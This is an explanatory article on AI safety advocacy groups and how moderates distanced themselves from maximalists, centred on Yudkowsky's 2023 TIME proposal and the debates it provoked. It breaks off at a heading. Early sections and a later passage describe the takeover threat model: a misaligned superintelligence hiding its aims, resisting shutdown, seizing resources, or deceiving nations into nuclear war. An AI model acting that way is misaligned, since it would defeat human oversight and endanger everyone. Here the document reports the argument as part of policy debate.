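# How moderate AI safety advocates distanced themselves from maximalist rhetoric

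## Who the moderates and the maximalists are

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many people in the field worry most that a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, could kill everyone. They disagree about how likely this is and what governments and companies should do. Maximalists believe that disaster is close to certain and that only an enforced worldwide stop can prevent it. Moderates share the fear but think disaster is less likely or call for less drastic measures, and since 2023 they have repeatedly distanced themselves from the maximalists in public.

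### Why some researchers expect the worst

The fear starts from how companies make AI. Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well, and its makers can only partly trace why it works. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making such a system pursue what people intend. The pessimists argue that the machine-learning methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder to work out, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported.

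If a system were smarter than any person and its aims were somewhat wrong, it would have a reason to take control and to hide the attempt, because more computers, more energy and protection from being switched off would help it achieve almost any aim. Humans would then have to outwit a system smarter than they are, and they could die simply because they were in the way.

Every step here is open to doubt. Alignment may turn out easier than it looks, or weaker systems may fail visibly and early enough for people to learn from the failures. People's estimates of the risk depend largely on how much hope they place in these possibilities, and the estimates vary enormously. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25% chance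 that AI goes "really, really badly", according to a news headline that Stop AI, a protest group, shared on social media. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, put their estimate in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These figures are hard to compare, since Amodei's phrase includes outcomes well short of extinction and the book's title is conditional on someone building superhuman AI.

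The American public's views also vary. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited polling in which 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% called that outcome almost certain.

### Odds, policy and tactics

People may call an advocate extreme because of the risk the advocate estimates, the size of the policy they want, or their tactics. Arguments about AI safety constantly confuse these, but an advocate can be extreme in one way and not in the others. Someone who puts the risk of everyone dying at 5% can still want a worldwide stop because they think that chance is too high. Someone who puts it at 95% may think a stop is politically hopeless and work on technical research instead. Either of them might or might not be willing to block a company's doors.

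A maximalist says that building superintelligence by anything like present methods will almost certainly kill everyone, and that the only adequate response is a halt, meaning an open-ended, enforced worldwide stop to building more powerful AI. A moderate takes catastrophic AI risk seriously but gives lower odds, asks for smaller measures, or both. The smaller measures include a pause, which is a temporary or conditional stop, and incremental measures that let development continue, such as testing, transparency laws, safety research and company safeguards. Neither definition depends on a person's tactics.

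### The organisations

MIRI is the main organization advocating the maximalist view, and its staff have worked out what a halt would involve. Yudkowsky and Soares published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany their book. They offer it as an illustration and admit they are not policymakers and know little international law. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher described an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. He discussed using sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure against violators. He conceded that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous AI work from benign work.

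PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, asks for nearly as much. In October 2024 it proposed that all UN member states sign a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (PauseAI, 2024). Developers could train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they could guarantee safety. The proposal sets the line at a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or capabilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. Today's leading models are far more powerful than GPT-4, so the rule would now cover all of them. PauseAI adds that if alignment proves unsolvable, nobody should ever train such systems, so the pause could become permanent. In September 2025 PauseAI dropped the word "temporary" from its public statement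 while insisting that its position was the same.

PauseAI takes no common position on how likely extinction is. According to its published values, it welcomes people who worry about extinction as well as people who worry about cybersecurity or democracy, provided they all want the pause. On the same page, it promises not to sugarcoat its message and tells members to be "extra careful to not look crazy". Its code of conduct commits protesters to nonviolence, respectful language and compliance with all applicable laws. The group is small. In their 2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes report that it has spent less than $600,000 in total since 2023 and that its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people.

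PauseAI US is a separate organisation led from Berkeley by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, she describes its aim as a treaty to pause frontier development (work on the most capable models) until there is representative oversight and a safe way forward. Yet PauseAI US tells donors that it can do good even if it never gets the treaty. It expects most of its benefit to come from shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public and be taken seriously, which would make moderate measures more feasible.

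Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both formerly active in PauseAI, founded the group in 2024. It embraces lawbreaking, which PauseAI forbids. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its approach with that of the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. In February 2025, police arrested three of its protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

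ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, lobbies and advertises rather than holding demonstrations. It once flew a blimp over an international AI summit. Its *Campaign Statement* for British politicians supports binding regulation of the most powerful AI, while another version supports an international regime to prohibit superintelligence outright. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts 125 signatories to the milder version by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, nearly all recruited by cold outreach. By September ControlAI was asking British politicians for a prohibition too. It drafted a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence for the Labour MP Alex Sobel to propose, though MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) cautions that such bills rarely become law without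 government backing.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has changed its policy position considerably. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed the second call within weeks, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. The institute is also PauseAI's largest single funder, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

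The incremental end includes the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit its signatories, among them OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, to any particular policy. Redwood Research studies safeguards that AI companies could adopt cheaply. Safety staff inside the companies play what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game", for instance by winning more computing power for alignment research. Critics fear that the companies use such work for "safetywashing", gaining good publicity while they continue development at full speed.

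| | Odds stated | Policy asked for | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Near certain doom by present methods | Halt by treaty | Books, research, policy proposals |
| Stop AI | No common figure | Permanent ban | Civil disobedience |
| PauseAI | No common figure | Treaty-backed pause with no end date | Lawful protest, lobbying |
| PauseAI US | No common figure | Treaty-backed pause | Lawful protest, lobbying, harsh criticism of individuals |
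| ControlAI | Extinction risk on a par with nuclear war | Binding regulation; ban on superintelligence | Lobbying, advertising |
| Future of Life Institute | No common figure | Six-month pause (2023); conditional ban (2025) | Open letters, grants |
| Center for AI Safety | Extinction risk, no figure | None specified in its 2023 statement | Research, expert statements |
| Redwood Research | No common figure | Cheap company safeguards | Research, persuading company staff |
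| Company safety staff | Vary widely | More safety work by their employers | Work from inside |

MIRI is at the maximalist end in its estimate of the odds of AI catastrophe and in the policies it wants, but it works like a think tank. Da Rui and Fournes class it with ControlAI as a "reformer" that works through institutions, and they reserve "rebel" for groups that build on general anti-AI feeling. Stop AI, the most confrontational of the nine groups, has attacked Yudkowsky on social media, and one of its prominent supporters, Émile Torres, is also a prominent critic of the AI safety field. The two PauseAI organisations want much the same treaty by the same lawful means, but they fell out over how to talk about people who work at AI companies.

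### Disputed labels

In 2025, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, defined "radicals" as people who spend their time advocating radical changes to how the world handles AI, most notably costly restrictions on its development. He named PauseAI and MIRI as examples. He defined "moderates" as people who look for measures that companies could take on a low budget, and for ways to raise that budget a little. He counted himself among the moderates and argued that their work makes it easier to think clearly.

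Shlegeris defines moderates and radicals by what they work on, not by the odds they give of an AI catastrophe. He said that he did not necessarily disagree with the radicals, that many of their projects excited him, and that he chose his own work partly as a matter of specialisation. Readers still objected to the labels. One complained that "radical" implies a judgment, since few people would call it radical to stop AI if everyone agreed that AI was about to kill them. Another pointed out that a person can hold moderate beliefs without following a moderate strategy, and vice versa. A third doubted that Shlegeris was a moderate at all, given his interest in striking deals with misaligned AIs.

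The labels also depend on who uses them, since PauseAI looks cautious from Stop AI's position and radical from Redwood's. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices instead of two opposing sides.

### Forms of distancing

Distancing is a public act that separates one advocate or group from another. The mildest form is stated disagreement, such as a critical book review or a short disclaimer. Da Rui and Fournes, for example, open their appeal by noting that PauseAI US is a distinct entity with a different approach. Condemnation is a stronger form, as when PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the April 2026 attack on Altman's home and said that the suspect had never been a member.

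Groups also cut ties with people. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked out" Stop AI's future founders because they wanted to break the law. The Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman as director of public engagement in 2025 but soon parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. In 2026 PauseAI withdrew its endorsement from the leadership of PauseAI US over attacks on people's character, in an email that a recipient published as *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Yudkowsky, who is not a moderate himself, commented that PauseAI had legitimate reasons to sever ties.

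People and groups also distance themselves by refusing to sign a statement, join a coalition, or provide funding. PauseAI's leaders say they will not ally with anyone they expect to foster violence. Refusals to fund are harder to trace because funders seldom explain why they did not make a grant. One commenter on the disendorsement claims that the grant-maker SFF blocked all its funding for advocacy, including funding for PauseAI.

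Some radicals are also hostile to moderates. A Stop AI protester took the stage at a 2025 conference of effective altruists, the philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, and called a speaker with a role in Anthropic's governance a murderer. But a researcher who works on something different, such as testing safeguards, and never mentions a treaty hasn't distanced themselves from anyone unless they say so.

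### Chronology

- 2022: In April Yudkowsky writes that humanity is not going to solve alignment. In November OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky writes in TIME that the dangers of AI might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as Semafor reported in *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023).
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk. Meindertsma founds PauseAI.
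- 2024: Kirchner and Reichstadter found Stop AI.
- September and October 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book. The Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- November 2025: OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices after callers tell police that Kirchner has threatened to murder people there.
- March 2026: The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI join trade unions and religious groups in signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).
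- April 2026: A 20-year-old man allegedly tries to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. On 12 September Amodei publishes an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk support it, as Yildirim reported in *Politicians to Humanity* (2026). President Trump responds to the calls by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI.

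## The 2023 TIME article and the first public separation

The first public separation came from the maximalist side. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and Yudkowsky refused to sign it. He explained in TIME on 29 March that the letter understated the danger and that a six-month pause was too little. He added that he respected the people who had signed and thought the pause would be better than nothing. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, did sign, so the organization's two best-known figures were split over the letter.

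### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months that would cover every key developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent experts auditing the results. The letter also proposed slower reforms, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. It stressed that it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

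*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute published two days after Yudkowsky's article, acknowledged that six months would not be enough for all this. The institute's staff hoped that a pause would build the political will for the rest. They answered the fear that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. As a precedent, they cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them safely.

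An indefinite stop would have to be enforced abroad, which a pause this short hardly requires. Most of what made Yudkowsky's article notorious follows from this difference.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. Researchers could not get there by trial and error, in his view, because the first serious failure would kill everyone, including the researchers. Nor did he see a plan at the leading companies. OpenAI intended to have a future AI work out alignment for it, and he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no plan at all. So he set out what he thought survival would require:

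1. Stop all new large training runs, everywhere and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.
2. Shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train the most powerful AI.
3. Cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years. Training methods keep improving, so developers could eventually build a dangerous system under a fixed cap.
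4. Make international agreements immediately, so that the forbidden work cannot move elsewhere, and track every GPU sold.
5. If intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and be willing to destroy the data centre from the air.
6. Make it explicit in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

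He would have liked to exempt AIs that learn only biology and never see text from the internet, but he was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated matters. He also wanted the United States to show China that it was not seeking an advantage.

In the article, Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner, whose daughter had just lost her first tooth. He wrote that his partner was grieving because she thought the girl would not get to grow up. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan. Two days later he called it a last resort and said he expected everyone to die.

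### From TIME to the White House

Many editors led with the airstrike, as in Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. Business Insider led with the demand to "shut it all down" instead. The harshest headline was Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. It is less unfair than Yudkowsky's defenders tended to think, since he had ranked extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war and believed that developing advanced AI under present conditions would cause extinction. But the headline omitted that he made the comparison to justify a treaty.

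The article reached the White House within a day. At the briefing on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked about the pause letter and whether the government would regulate AI as its signatories wished. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied that the administration had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October and had a "comprehensive process" under way. Doocy then cited an expert from MIRI who warned that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she would agree that this "does not sound good". The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter from the room and from Jean-Pierre. Doocy continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre mentioned the comprehensive process again and later thanked him for the drama.

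Fox reporters followed up with the National Security Council and had received no comment after more than 24 hours, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. Other outlets focused on the laughter. The Independent put it in the headline of *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023), and Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* treated the exchange as comedy.

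Jean-Pierre heard the moderate request and the maximalist warning within a couple of minutes, gave both much the same non-answer, and laughed only at the second. The laughter is weak evidence of how officials would have taken the argument from someone who was serious about it, because Doocy played the line for effect, as Jean-Pierre remarked at the time. Doocy also never mentioned airstrikes or nuclear war, so the room was laughing at the prediction of extinction, which Yudkowsky could not honestly have left out of his case.

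### Violence or treaty enforcement?

Among people who already followed AI risk, the argument was mostly about the article's mention of an airstrike. Critics accused Yudkowsky of advocating violence. His defenders replied that he had only described how treaties work. They argued that every law ultimately rests on people with guns, and that states have sometimes threatened or used force over nuclear and biological weapons. They worried that people who heard "he advocated violence" would picture one country, or one person, bombing data centres, when he had asked for an international coalition.

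Yudkowsky made a similar argument on 30 March, in the first of two notes that readers later added to copies of the article. He said that people usually reserve the word "violence" for unlawful force, not lawful force. He wrote that he had been explicit about the harm his policy could cause because George Orwell had taught him that brutal policies win support when their advocates hide the harm in vague language. He thought that describing a call for law as a call for violence punished honesty and might even encourage terrorism.

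Yudkowsky's opponents answered that states rarely start wars over arms treaties, and that most treaties rest on sanctions or on each side's threat to stop complying if the other side stops. One commenter on a repost of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* knew of no treaty that authorises force against a country that never signed it, except for defence pacts that apply after an attack on a member. Governments had not made such an agreement even to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The commenter objected that Yudkowsky wanted states to approve the use of force in a way they never had before, and thought the quarrel over the word "violence" missed this point.

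The critics have the stronger argument here, because Yudkowsky wrote about a country "outside the agreement". A country that has not signed a treaty cannot violate it, so attacking that country would be preventive war rather than treaty enforcement in the ordinary sense. In his second note, on 31 March, Yudkowsky accepted most of this, agreeing that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that an alliance which declares its intent to strike a non-signatory is "extraordinary". But he argued that the plan could not work if every country had to join voluntarily.

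His precedent was Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. The commenter thought Israel had been right to attack but pointed out that the raid was unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it. Osirak shows that a state may bomb a facility it fears, but it is not a precedent for a group of states committing in advance to bomb any such facility, whoever owns it.

Yudkowsky never proposed using nuclear weapons, so the critics who said he wanted nuclear strikes were wrong. He explained that by "some risk of nuclear exchange" he meant that the coalition should bomb a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The original sentence was easy to misread because it does not make clear who would fire first.

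Yudkowsky was so explicit because he thought it safest to announce well beforehand what would trigger an attack. Suppose Britain, the United States and China all believed that a large Russian GPU cluster could kill their populations, but Russia expected them to back down if it threatened a nuclear response. Russia might then build the cluster, and the others might bomb it anyway. Yudkowsky thought both world wars had begun through this kind of misunderstanding.

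### The case against brinkmanship

A critic soon published a fuller rebuttal of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site. The critic conceded that the proposal might be reasonable for someone who put the odds of doom near 100%, but was writing for the majority of the forum's readers, who put the odds much lower.

The critic began by reversing the threat, imagining that Xi Jinping declared AI an existential danger and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China would bomb Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1%, because American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect any concession to invite further ultimatums. They would probably speed up their AI research and hide their data centres. At the deadline, China would either back down, having gained nothing, or start what might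 become a nuclear war.

Yudkowsky imagined a coalition rather than a lone rival, so a country that defied most of the great powers would have fewer friends and less reason to think they were bluffing. One defender expected smaller countries to give in, and others pointed to Israel's strikes on Osirak and, in 2007, on a suspected Syrian reactor, neither of which led to a full war. But in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The critic had anticipated the coalition and argued that a nuclear-armed country outside it would respond just as the United States does in the story, and nobody in the exchange had a good answer to that.

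The critic added that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war would be willing to try other measures first. They could spend billions or even trillions on alignment research and recruit the best people in every field. They could sanction a defiant country, cut its internet access or stop its chip supply. The risk from AI would also be lower in such a world than it is today, so there would be less to gain from a dangerous threat.

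Defenders answered that force would come last, after diplomacy and sanctions, so the alternatives do not replace it. That is fair, but it does not answer the claim that the risk itself would fall, which depends on whether money can speed up alignment. Yudkowsky thought the work might need decades and allowed no second attempts, so on his view a trillion dollars might not speed it up enough. Someone who sees alignment as a more ordinary research problem would expect a rich and frightened world to make quick progress.

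The moral objection concerned weaker countries. The critic imagined Uganda building an AI to find a cure for a disease that was killing its people, and foreign powers ordering it to stop under a treaty it had never signed, then bombing it. The critic thought this would be wrong even if the foreign powers offered compensation, and reminded effective altruists that after the fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of their main donors, they had promised to avoid ethically dubious means. Yudkowsky's exemption for biology might have spared Uganda, but he was quite willing to give it up. A global health worker also worried that rich countries which had already profited from AI could use the danger of extinction as an excuse to keep poorer ones from catching up. Yudkowsky's general reply was that his frankness about force let people argue, as this objection does, that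 the treaty was not worth the force it required.

Finally, the critic argued that a hostile AI could exploit the policy. An AI that could survive a nuclear war might try to start one, and it would only have to convince the world that some nuclear-armed country was hiding GPU clusters, much as false claims about weapons of mass destruction preceded the invasion of Iraq. Yudkowsky expects humanity to lose to such an AI whatever its method, so in his view this concern comes too late. But bad intelligence, or a government that wanted a pretext, could produce the same false alarm without any AI.

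Readers also disagreed about how much the odds of doom mattered. One thought the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who put them below 20%. Others thought 5% or 10% was enough to justify drastic controls, and one found it odd that the difference between 10% and 90% could decide the matter. A critic of the airstrike passage explained the disagreement better. This person put the chance of extinction this century above 10% but the risk from any single AI system trained in the next five years below 1%, and doubted that bombing GPU clusters would do much for safety anyway. To justify attacking a particular data centre, one needs to believe that it is dangerous and that destroying it would help, and a high estimate of extinction risk over the century doesn't establish either.

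### Who stepped away

Few people separated themselves formally. The Future of Life Institute perhaps had the most to lose if people confused its letter with Yudkowsky's article, but its FAQ does not mention him. Its staff wrote there that they did not want a ban on all AI research and that signatories did not have to agree with them on everything. Some readers may have taken this as a hint, but it did not amount to distancing, and Soares was among the signatories.

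Most of the open disagreement came from individuals on forums, many writing under pseudonyms. One thought the proposal would fail and the field would lose credibility, especially among people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. The global health worker had heard that outsiders thought the article read like the work of a terrorist organisation, and asked whether it represented AI safety as a whole. Another commenter predicted attacks on GPU clusters and people who work in AI. One reader advised against showing the article to outsiders because it might turn newcomers against effective altruism.

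Others were less sure that the article alienated anyone. One forum member sent it to four friends with no connection to the field. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but trusted the experts enough to favour a drastic slowdown. Another wanted safeguards and found the article overwrought. The member acknowledged that four friends of an effective altruist do not represent TIME's readers, but their reactions were more favourable than many on the forum had feared.

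Others took a middle position. Some endorsed the article and also signed the pause letter. One writer who shared most of Yudkowsky's fears defended him against the charge of advocating violence, but said that he himself would have left out the two most quoted sentences and still asked for an international ban on large training runs. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about rhetoric but very little about policy.

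### A sentence for people who disagreed

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety tried to gather support without asking for any policy. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full statement of 30 May, a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement's wording avoids nearly everything people had fought over in March. "Mitigating" the risk could mean a worldwide halt, a licensing scheme or a research grant. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign next to someone who put it at 99%. It also gives no date and doesn't claim that current systems are dangerous. The word "alongside" matters too, because Yudkowsky had put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a nuclear exchange, while signatories only had to put the two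 dangers in the same class.

The statement was deliberately brief. Some experts had thought the pause letter exaggerated the risk, and others had accepted the risk but not the remedy. To avoid the same objections, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, left out what he called "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a long list "dilutes the message", Techyes reported. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* also attributed the brevity to a wish to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or remedies.

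The new statement succeeded at least in attracting signatures. Few people at the leading AI labs had signed the pause letter, but Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the new statement. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign.

The organisers also wanted to make the subject easier to talk about. Their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), refers to the difficulty of voicing concern about AI's most severe risks. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Hendrycks called the statement a "coming out" for people in the industry and said that many outsiders, and even some AI researchers, wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* says the organisers hoped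 to bring extinction risk further into the Overton window. Some admirers of Yudkowsky's article thought it had the same effect, and praised him for showing how large a request the danger called for.

The statement was so broad that it committed nobody to anything, and a chief executive could sign it and keep training the next model. The Center for AI Safety supported particular policies separately. In its *AI Safety Newsletter* of June 2023, its staff endorsed proposals from researchers who worked on present-day harms, such as making developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause. They also reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had shared the statement and said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

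The newsletter also mentioned Jean-Pierre's laughter and contrasted it with a new White House research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. It did not establish what had changed the administration's tone. The pause letter, the TIME article and the statement all appeared within ten weeks, while ChatGPT was separately making AI a political issue, so the timing alone cannot show which of them mattered.

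## The case for the uncompromising message

The Center for AI Safety attracted its signatories by leaving out odds and policies, while MIRI chose to state both as plainly as it could. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first in almost two years, that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. Its staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to hold back frontier AI for a very long time.

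MIRI's communications manager explained the approach in a strategy document the same year. MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff, but also their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the voters they want to please. Several people had urged the manager to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window and save up credibility. The manager thought they meant well but rejected the advice for three reasons. Plenty of other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach. Audiences were numb to ordinary politics and knew when someone was manipulating them. And nobody would agree to something as drastic as a worldwide shutdown without hearing the full reason for it. MIRI accepted that some people might stop inviting it to things for a while.

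The strategy was quite cautious in other ways. MIRI left protests to others, though some staff joined as individuals. It also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky.

### Honesty

The simplest reason for advocates to tell people that superintelligence will kill everyone is that they believe it. Yudkowsky told one reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing the reporter. Someone who holds that view but talks to politicians about deepfakes instead is hiding their real concern.

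Soares argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that listeners tend to notice when people argue from a problem they consider secondary. Their arguments don't quite fit together, because they don't believe the problem is the important one. Listeners conclude that they are confused or hiding something, and in either case won't want them as allies.

MIRI also claimed that many people at the pragmatic organisations agreed with it in private and softened the message in public. Some evidence of such reticence came in September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said almost everyone there and at OpenAI believed there was a decent chance that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Merchant (2026) reported in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that researchers still working at both companies then confirmed publicly that they were worried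 too. These researchers had mostly kept quiet about their fear, but that doesn't mean they secretly agreed with MIRI, since a decent chance is much lower than 99.5%.

Lawfare's review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called its thesis unproven because it rests on open questions, such as whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Given more room on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares limited his claim to AI built soon, with anything like modern methods and today's poor understanding, conditions that the book's title omits.

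The honesty argument holds despite this objection, because honest people can only report the odds they believe. But it applies to any estimate, so someone who puts the risk at 10% has the same duty to say so, including when a better-known ally is telling the public that everyone will die. If honesty justifies MIRI's bluntness, it also justifies a good deal of the moderates' distancing.

### Adequacy

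MIRI's second argument is that smaller measures won't save anyone. It feared that the usual legislative bargaining would weaken most laws meant to keep humanity alive until they no longer worked. It thought legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that superintelligence would kill them and their children. Soares says that for years he has watched acquaintances in policy warn about bioterrorists using ChatGPT without winning any measure that would prevent superintelligence. He doubts there is time to start with familiar problems and work up to superintelligence.

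The treaty also depends on blunt messaging. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that countries would keep to a ban because their leaders would be afraid of dying. They concede that if leaders saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, some government might be reckless enough to gamble. In that case, they would rely on an alliance willing to use force. So a campaign that persuaded every government the risk was 5% would still leave some of them with a motive to cheat.

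AI experts also tend to put the chance of human extinction at 5%, which is a problem for this argument. That was the median estimate in a late-2023 survey of nearly 3,000 of them, which *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) cited alongside an interview with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to convince governments that the typical expert is badly wrong.

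Critics reply that a measure can help without being enough. *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements* argues that domestic rules can standardise audits, create liability and fund enforcement, all of which a treaty may need later. MIRI partly agrees. While it works towards a shutdown, it asks governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power and procedures that would let them halt dangerous development if they chose to. In a note to their draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that worried governments may prefer to start with smaller steps.

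The adequacy argument is therefore a good reason for MIRI to say that audits and transparency laws won't be enough, but it gives little reason to oppose them unless they make people complacent. It also depends heavily on near-certainty of doom. If present methods almost guarantee failure, more testing will mostly confirm that. But someone who puts the risk at 10% must think that developers will probably control superintelligence or that something else will prevent disaster, in which case better testing or more safety research could plausibly prevent some of the remaining disasters.

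### "Then don't build it"

When campaigners describe the risk to people with no background in AI, they often find that people ask why anyone is building the technology. Elmore made this response central to her 2023 case for public advocacy. She thought "Align AI" was useless as a slogan because few people understand alignment, and "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. "Pause AI" was hard to misunderstand, and it led people to ask why anyone was building AI at all. She also thought that safety researchers who worked at AI companies confused the public. Most people don't expect someone to help build a dangerous technology in order to protect them from it, so they may suspect the researcher is insincere.

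Soares has a similar story of experts being more timid than a politician. At dinners in Washington, he heard people "concerned about AI" bring up terrorists, and an elected official answer that he was more worried about self-improving AI that might wipe out humanity and might exist within three years. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that humans "have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist". He admitted that the message might turn some people off, but thought somebody had to say it and see how the world responded. It did turn some people off, including Stephen Marche, who reviewed the book for The New York Times and compared reading it to spending time with annoying students on mushrooms.

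These stories show that blunt conversations can go well, but not how often they do. The officials who have dinner with Soares are probably more interested in AI than most. MIRI found it hard to measure which of its op-eds, podcasts and interviews worked. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by an effective altruist new to the field, asks whether talk of catastrophe moves outsiders, given that the EU has delayed and weakened parts of its AI Act and a British AI bill has stalled.

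By September 2026, fear of AI had reached ordinary people. Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, wrote that his family was constantly messaging him about it, but he credited the stream of warnings from people inside the AI companies. These insiders may be more persuasive than MIRI because they are criticising their own employers. It would take experiments to find out whether blunt language itself persuades people. The argument doesn't need near-certainty, since a 10% chance of everyone dying is enough to make people ask why anyone is building AI.

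### Voters whom politicians can count

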